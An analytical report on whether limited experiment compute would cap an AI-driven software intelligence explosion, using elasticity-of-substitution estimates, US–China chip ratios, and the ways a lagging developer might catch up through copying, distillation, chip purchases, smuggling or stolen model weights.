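Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a cluster of chips that can run 100 experiments a day, so each researcher gets a turn every ten days. After full automation the company has a million AI researchers, but the cluster still runs 100 experiments a day, so each researcher gets a turn about every 27 years.

The extra researchers can still help by thinking harder about which experiments to run, catching errors before a run starts and stopping failing runs early. How far this makes up for the missing experiments depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can replace experiments, and research has no maximum speed. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiment compute caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are. If σ is zero,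 every idea needs a fixed amount of experiment compute, and extra researchers add nothing.

Economists usually describe such a pair of inputs with this formula:

pace of research = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the formula, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labor, both set to 1 today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses the formula to calculate how fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips. The table applies it to several values of σ.

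| σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of σ has little effect when labor increases tenfold, but with a millionfold increase it determines whether progress only doubles in speed or accelerates explosively. Economists' estimates of σ for labor and capital in other industries imply a maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's. Skeptics of a software explosion have cited an estimate of roughly 0.7 for US manufacturing, which implies a maximum of about six times today's speed.

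These maximums also depend on the starting mix of researchers and compute. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version (*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*) objects that the calculation assumes companies are not already short of either. If one slow researcher had all of today's chips, the same formula would put a low limit on what billions of better researchers could add, which is absurd. Compute has grown much faster than staff, so companies may already be short of researchers, and the true maximum may be higher.

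### Two estimates from company budgets

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. In their model, software progress depends on both research labor and research compute. After full automation, labor grows as software improves, while compute stays fixed. Whether an explosion follows depends on σ, as shown here in terms of *r*, the returns to research effort.

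| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* is above 1, as before |
| Exactly 1 | *r* is above 1 divided by labor's share of research effort |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If σ is exactly 1 and labor's share is half, *r* has to exceed 2, which is above all the central estimates for language models, computer vision and chess. Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

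Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they collected the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of the chips the company probably used, and the compute it spent on training. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

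Prices reveal σ because a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips when people become relatively expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation, allowing for constant differences between companies:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

This compute version gives an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. Labor and compute look like strong substitutes, so scarce chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

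The frontier-experiment version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best models:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* reflects how well results carry over from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. Fitting this version requires adding training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labor and frontier experiments therefore seem to be almost perfect complements, so a million extra researchers would achieve very little.

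The same budgets suggest that compute can substitute for researchers if the input is measured as raw compute, but not if it is measured as near-frontier experiments. Compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a substitute. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If companies spent more on experiments even as the price rose, they probably could not do without them.

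Most of the robustness checks preserve the contrast. Using only DeepMind, which has the best pay data, gives estimates of 2.30 in the compute version and −0.01 in the other, and using only the years since 2020 gives 1.49 and −0.77. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate in the compute version to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, so even the optimistic result is not secure.

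The assumed ratio of research to training compute is the weakest part of the data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, almost the reverse of the assumed split. The ratio's size would not matter if it were constant, but nobody has shown that it was. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong.

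Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Better software relieves the shortage if they don't, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If experiments do have to grow, it doesn't help, because it makes them and the frontier models more powerful by the same factor.

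Forethought replies to the frontier-experiment version that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips in that time, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. The reply is strong against the extreme case of a σ near zero but weaker against milder complementarity, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and could have made up for part of the loss.

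Better extrapolation could also reduce the need for large runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve the methods. But Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time improvement in *x* does not change the condition for an explosion. It raises the maximum speed of progress, which then slows as ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to learn more and more from each unit of experiment compute. *TasteVal* finds that AI systems have been improving quickly at choosing experiments, which is some evidence that this could happen.

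Davidson also doubts that the estimates from other industries apply. They come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test ideas on small models, and a washing machine factory has no equivalent. Finally, even if compute limits most routes to better AI software, developers need only one that it doesn't limit, such as improving the tools around an existing model.

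Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. If so, limits on experiments would have little effect early in an explosion but a large one after a few orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress. Davidson gives a tentative 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five OOMs in less than a year without more hardware. That range rests on judgment, but it is more useful than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates alone.

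### Software gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments are less informative if the best ideas work only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold at small scale. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for progress between 2012 and 2023.

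They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes and extrapolated the results to 2023 training budgets. At that scale, the total gain was 3,360-fold. (The 6,930-fold figure above comes from a previous version of the calculation.) Measured in OOMs, 88% of the gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

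The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. It also leaves out most progress since 2023, including reinforcement learning. Even so, it weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years. If much of the measured progress came from running a few ideas at ever larger scale, steady progress does not show that researchers could have made it without growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important idea may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so a company that relied on small experiments might discard it.

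Because the gains from an algorithm can grow with compute, a leaked algorithm is also worth less to a follower with fewer chips, though the effect is probably moderate for a fourfold difference in compute. The transformer's advantage rose from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 352-fold at 2023 levels, when budgets were thousands of times larger. A fourfold shortage would therefore reduce the benefit by tens of percent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that even if gains depend on scale, smaller developers still catch up in the long run if some progress spreads through the field, but that result is less relevant to an explosion lasting months.

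### How one elasticity affects both sides

A low σ slows the leader and also makes it harder for the follower to overcome a chip shortage. In the next table, both sides have 1,000 times today's research labor, but the follower has only a quarter of the leader's experiment compute.

| σ | Leader's pace, compared with today | Follower's pace, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | 97% |
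| 1 | 32 times | 50% |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32% |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 25% |

If thinking easily replaces experiments, the leader's progress accelerates sharply and the follower's shortage of experiment chips hardly matters. A six-month lead then produces a large capability gap because the leader is advancing so fast. If experiments are essential, the leader's progress accelerates only mildly, but the follower advances at little more than a quarter of the leader's pace. The gap opens slowly, and the lead grows in months as well as in orders of magnitude.

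The table understates the follower's disadvantage because AI researchers also run on chips. If a follower has a quarter of the leader's total chips, equally good software and the same division of chips between tasks, it can run a quarter as many AI researchers and experiments. Because both inputs are a quarter of the leader's, total research effort is too, whatever the value of σ. The value of σ affects the comparison only if the follower has another source of research labor, such as a large human workforce.

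### The speed penalty

The growth equation turns this shortage of chips into a slower pace. After full automation, software improves at a rate proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), where *C* is the stock of chips and *A* is the level of software. If two developers have the same software and equally good research methods, everything except the chips cancels out:

follower's pace ÷ leader's pace = (compute ratio)^λ

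If λ is 0.5, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips progresses at half the leader's pace. The gap in pace is smaller than the gap in chips because the leader's additional researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

λ here must cover all research effort, including experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, λ is 0.6, while the exponent for research labor alone is 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips would progress at 66% of the leader's pace, but that only accounts for its having fewer researchers. Accounting for its fewer experiments as well lowers the figure to 44%.

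In the median run of that simulation, the leader makes three years of progress in 7.3 months. A follower that started six months later and moved at half the leader's pace would need 14.6 months to make the same progress, so the lead at that level would have grown from 6 months to 13.3.

The exponent changes from λ to β if the leader and follower are compared at the same effective compute instead of the same software level. This is because a follower with a quarter of the chips needs software four times as efficient to match the leader's effective compute. That software supports more researchers per chip, but it also means that the follower has already used up more of the easy ideas. If *r* is close to 1, λ and β are almost equal, so the choice of comparison matters little. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, the follower's pace is 35% of the leader's at the same software level and 50% at the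 same effective compute.

Fewer chips also make the follower's models weaker directly. If the follower has the same software as the leader but a quarter of the training compute, its best model is 0.6 OOM behind. But a lead measured from model scores already includes this effect, so adding 0.6 OOM to a gap calculated from that lead would count the shortage twice.

### How many chips each side has

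The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Those shares would give the United States about 14 million and China about 2 million.

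China's usable compute may be larger than published counts suggest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little. Counts of chips inside China also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Measuring in H100 equivalents adjusts for the speed of Chinese chips, but not for how hard they are to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

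Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, which AI chips need, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

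The difference is also large at single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

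National chip totals are still a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, which depends on how many chips work on one project. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of that compute serves cloud customers and ordinary products. A government that gathered its country's chips into one project could make up for part of a national shortage.

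AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the *AI 2027* scenario against the charge that it underestimates China, puts the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China moves two thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10% of the world total. The leading US project has 15–20%, so the fivefold US advantage between countries shrinks to less than twofold between their leading projects.

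The table applies the speed penalty to these cases. The third row combines the scenario's degree of concentration with Epoch AI's newer, lower figure for China's share.

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Follower's pace if λ = 0.5 | Follower's pace if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and OpenAI, 2024 | 0.10–0.20 | 32–45% | 18–30% |
| All of China and all of the US, October 2026 | 0.14 | 37% | 23% |
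| National project with two thirds of China's current share | 0.33–0.44 | 58–67% | 44–54% |
| National project in the *AI 2027* scenario | 0.50–0.67 | 71–82% | 59–74% |

How many chips each side concentrates in one project matters about as much as the uncertainty in λ. With a λ of 0.5, a Chinese project could run at anywhere from a third to four fifths of the leader's pace, depending on that concentration.

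The formula does not yet describe the race by itself. On Epoch AI's trend line, the US lead grew by only one month between July 2025 and July 2026, whereas it would grow by about seven and a half months a year if Chinese developers moved at 37% of the US pace. People still do much of the research, and their number does not depend on chips. Chinese developers also learn from US models and publications. The penalty would apply in full only after both sides had automated their research, and only if the follower could no longer learn from the leader.

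### Models in which compute is the driver

An explosion that lasted years would give both sides time to add chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's stock grew at that rate, it would be 1.6 times as large after six months and more than six times as large after two years.

*Compute-centric* models treat this growth as a central part of the story. Tom Davidson built an influential early one in 2023, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published. It follows the effective compute of the largest training run:

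effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The best guess was that this would require four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, with anything from one to eight plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an OOM a year, so the transition would take eight years. In the full model, the best guess fell to five years because partly automated research speeds up software and chip design, and a growing economy pays for larger training runs. Across many simulations with random inputs, the median was about three years, and one simulation in ten gave less than ten months.

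The growth rates now look slow, since effective compute has been growing by at least one order of magnitude a year. The model also focuses on the period before full automation, whereas the later software-only models cover what happens afterward. Davidson did guess that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year, mainly because software research would speed up more than tenfold.

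In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, investment drives AI progress. Investors can buy chips or pay for better chip designs or software. Better software immediately improves every existing chip, while a better design improves only chips made afterward. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises economic output and funds more investment.

*GATE* also includes delays and limits that software-only models leave out. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Progress in hardware and software slows as it approaches a ceiling. But the model measures research input in dollars, so it has no separate shortage of experiment compute. It also has a single planner for the whole world, so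 it has no leader or follower.

For a US lead, the two kinds of model differ mostly in how long the explosion lasts. In a software-only model, the compute ratio is fixed, and the main threat to the lead is that ideas leak. In a compute-centric model, the explosion lasts long enough for money, factories and electricity to change that ratio. A rival that builds faster can then overtake a lead in chips, even though chips cannot leak as algorithms can.

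### Why a later explosion favors China

*Why America Wins* bases its conclusion mostly on compute. It predicts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028 because the United States and its allies control the machines and factories that make the best chips. Chinese AI companies were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as US companies in 2025, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls made compute 60% more expensive for them.

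It goes too far in using the limits on experiments to dismiss China's larger supply of scientists. In the group's forecast, a talent pool 1,000 times as large, in which every AI worker matches the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times as fast. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter. But if every doubling of talent helped equally, a fourfold advantage would almost double the speed of progress in the same forecast, about as much as four times the chips would with a λ of 0.5. The argument is stronger after full automation, when human talent no longer limits the amount of research labor.

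The AI Futures Project concedes that all this depends on timing. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. China can also expand its electricity supply more easily, which matters more as data centers grow. The group agrees that China would be "in a strong position" if the explosion came in the 2030s. In a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors goes further and sees a very serious chance that China overtakes the United States in both compute and frontier AI after 2030.

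Evidence from 2026 supports the near-term part of this argument. China's share of AI compute is lower than the 15% the group expected to last through 2027, and Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's. If full automation comes in 2027, as members of the group now expect, China would be clearly short of chips when the explosion began. A delay of five years or more, whether from technical obstacles or a deliberate slowdown, could end the shortage before then.

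## Estimating what the follower can copy, buy or steal

After full automation, a shortage of chips would slow Chinese research, but it would have its full effect only if Chinese developers had to make every discovery themselves. Today they also benefit from *spillovers*, meaning knowledge they gain without doing the research, and from access to US chips and AI services.

Copying takes time, which limits how far it can close a lead:

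shortest lead through copying = time until the knowledge gets out + time to put it to use

If the two add up to six months, copying helps a follower that is twelve months behind but not one that is three months behind, which would reach the same capability sooner by itself. The same delay also leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. Six months of progress is half an order of magnitude (OOM) at one OOM a year, but 2.4 OOMs just after full automation in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

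### Ideas, papers and people

Researchers change jobs and talk to colleagues at other companies, and a company can work out much of a rival's method from its papers and products. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big AI companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Even the news that a method works helps rivals, who will then spend heavily on an approach they had considered a gamble.

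Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how long copying takes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 and, by a rough estimate, used a tenth of o1's training compute.

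Epoch AI still doubts that copied ideas could make up for the tenfold shortage of compute that many Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out for themselves what works.

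Knowledge also flows to the leader. 祁 points out that US companies have adopted Chinese methods for running models cheaply. US companies can also outbid Chinese companies for staff. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to US institutions stay there.

An explosion would close most of these channels. Today a company that isolates its researchers to protect its secrets may drive them to quit, so the AI Futures Project does not expect leaks to stop entirely by 2027 or 2028. After full automation, the leader could keep secrets much more easily, because its researchers would be AI systems that run on its own chips and do not change jobs, and few people would know about any particular discovery. News that full automation had succeeded would probably still get out and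 might persuade a government to put its country's chips into one project, but that project would have to do the research itself.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model skips the research and the training run, and needs only the chips to run it. The need for chips has become a bigger obstacle. In the CFR interview, McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too large for a desktop computer and needs advanced AI chips, almost all of which come from US companies.

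Open models lag closed ones by four months on average, and Epoch AI describes this lag as roughly constant over time. It is a poor measure of what China can copy, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. It is a better guide for a third country, which could use open models to stay about four months behind the public frontier without training any models itself.

The lag would probably grow during an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger US lead, describes the same shift among Chinese developers generally. A company whose model could do all AI research would have a much stronger reason to keep it closed, since publishing the weights would let every competitor with enough chips use the model for its own research.

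### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, transfers skills without revealing how the rival developed them. It needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains much higher counts.

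| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Some of the increase may come from better detection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. Either most of Alibaba's traffic came after June 5, or Anthropic had missed much of it.

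NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory's dates are not all reliable, since it lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model. 祁 points out that the exchange counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. McGuire reports that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Claude Fable's. This evidence from outside Anthropic makes distillation likely but does not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it.

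Epoch AI's best guess, based on thin evidence, is that distillation lets a company approach the frontier with several times less compute, though not ten times less. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only part of its training method. Savings on single benchmarks can be much larger, but developers may have tuned the models to those tests.

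Distillation also works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Skills a model develops through long trial and error are hard to transfer by example alone, so the follower still needs chips and training environments for its own reinforcement learning.

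If "several times" means three to six, distillation saves the follower 0.5 to 0.8 OOM, or roughly two to nine months of progress at the current 1 to 2.4 OOMs a year. The measured US lead of five to eight months already reflects this help, so ending distillation completely might eventually add two to nine months to it.

### When the best models stay inside the company

Distillation requires a model that outsiders can use. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards can also make public models harder to distill. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up, and turned to models with weaker protection.

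Kimi K3 gives an idea of how long distillation takes when the leader does release its models. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 less than two months after Fable 5 came out, but almost five months after Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, a model of about the same strength. Most of the longer gap was Anthropic's release delay. Kimi K3 still scored lower than Fable 5.

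In Davidson and Houlden's median run of an intelligence explosion, the leader makes almost two years of progress in the first 4.6 months after full automation. A follower that took as long as Moonshot would be learning from a model almost two orders of magnitude behind the leader's latest.

If the leader released nothing new after automating its research, distillation could bring the follower no further than the last public model. That could still shorten the lead, because the last public model might be only slightly too weak to automate AI research, and learning from it would help the follower automate its own research sooner. In that case, distillation would help the follower most before the explosion, when US companies still have a commercial reason to sell their best models.

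### Paying for access to US models

Chinese companies also use US models to do research. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so these companies went through intermediaries. This access helps immediately, whereas distillation requires a new training run.

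The traffic is already large enough that it would matter if it reached an automated researcher. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 30 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a task of up to eight hours, that would be enough for about 60,000 tasks a day. OpenAI's chips could do more than 300 times as many, but 60,000 is still a lot when the leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

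A follower with this access could therefore automate much of its research as soon as the leader started selling an automated researcher, even if its own models were months behind. It would still need its own chips for experiments. It also couldn't rely on access to US models, because the leader could keep the system for internal use or cut off a customer within minutes.

### Legal chip purchases

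Buying chips raises the follower's compute ratio, which is its stock of usable AI chips divided by the leader's. The stocks estimated earlier were 2 million H100 equivalents in China and 14.4 million in the United States, a ratio of 0.14.

In January 2026, the US government began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000.

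Those approvals are large compared with Chinese production. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an average estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It calculates that 700,000 to 900,000 imported H200s would roughly triple the computing power that Chinese companies could otherwise add.

Actual deliveries have been much smaller. The records mark the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). A Commerce Department official described H200 exports up to mid-July as minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A limited number reached China in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally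 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data center sales to China.

### Rented and smuggled chips

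Chinese companies can also use US chips without importing them. *2028* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule to restrict such rentals. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule requires overseas data centers serving companies in China and some other countries to identify the end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang writes that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days. Either way, it is too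 recent to have changed much.

*U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's country shares put about 18% of the world's AI compute, or 3.6 million H100 equivalents, outside the US and China, which is a rough upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent there. If they rented a quarter of it, they would have another 900,000 H100 equivalents.

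Smuggling is even harder to measure. *2028* reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 per H100 equivalent, they amount to about 60,000 H100 equivalents. This is one alleged case, so the total is probably larger. Published estimates of China's stock may already include some smuggled chips.

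The next table adds each quantity separately to China's stock and holds the US stock constant. It counts every approved or requested chip as one H100 equivalent. The last two columns apply the speed penalty from the previous section.

| Addition to China's stock | H100 equivalents added | Compute ratio | Follower's pace if λ = 0.5 | Follower's pace if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.14 | 37% | 23% |
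| One alleged smuggling case | 60,000 | 0.14 | 38% | 23% |
| One quarter of licensed sales | 100,000 | 0.15 | 38% | 24% |
| All approved chips | 879,000 | 0.20 | 45% | 30% |
| A quarter of compute outside both countries | 900,000 | 0.20 | 45% | 30% |
| All requested chips | 3.4 million | 0.38 | 61% | 48% |

With a λ of 0.5, the lead would grow by 7.5 months a year after both sides had automated their research. Delivering every approved chip would slow that growth to 6.6 months a year, and delivering every requested chip would slow it to 4.7. Known purchases so far make almost no difference to the national ratio. The chips could matter more to a single project, since the approved ones have almost eleven times the computing power of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia.

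Rented chips are less dependable during an intelligence explosion than chips inside China, because their owner can cut off access or a government can order the owner to. With a lead of three to twelve months, new chips ordered after the leader had automated its research might also arrive too late. And because the US stock keeps growing, China would have to keep buying chips just to hold the ratio of its stock to the US stock steady.

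### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is the fastest way to catch up. The thief needs no training run and does not have to understand how the leader built the model. If it steals the leader's latest model, its lag falls to zero for a moment. Afterward, the lead depends on how quickly the thief can improve what it stole:

lead after a theft = age of the stolen version + (1 − thief's relative pace) × time since the theft

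The relative pace is the thief's research speed as a share of the leader's speed at the same software level. If a thief stole the latest version and made no progress of its own, its lag would equal the time since the theft. If it progressed at half the leader's pace, it would be six months behind a year after the theft.

The thief would be slower because it could run fewer copies. The table assumes that the thief has a quarter of the leader's chips, and therefore half the leader's pace if λ is 0.5. The leader follows Davidson and Houlden's median run and has a six-month lead before the theft, which happens on the day the leader automates its research. The gaps cover software only.

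| Months since the leader's full automation | Leader's gain | Gap without theft | Gap with theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 OOM | 0 |
| 6 | 2.4 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |
| 12 | 4.4 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs |

The theft reduces the gap by more than an order of magnitude even a year later, because the thief starts its own intelligence explosion six months sooner. But by then the leader would be six months ahead again, compared with nine months without the theft.

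The real gap would also include training compute. The leader has already trained the stolen model, so the thief's shortage of chips does not weaken it at first. But if the thief has a quarter of the leader's chips when it trains a successor, that successor will be another 0.6 OOM weaker at equal software.

Repeated theft would be much worse for the leader. A thief that moved at half the leader's pace but stole the newest version every three months would never be more than a month and a half behind. A single theft of weights that were already six months old would give a follower six months behind only a second model to study.

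RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security for AI developers. Only the highest is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, and RAND judged that reaching it would take years and require help from national security agencies. This is a reason to take theft by a government seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such theft is, and companies' defenses may have improved since.

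The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, treats theft as likely but not enough for China to catch up. China steals the weights of the leading US project's model in early 2027 and also steals algorithmic secrets, yet it stays three to six months behind. The AI Futures Project attributes the remaining gap to China having less compute.

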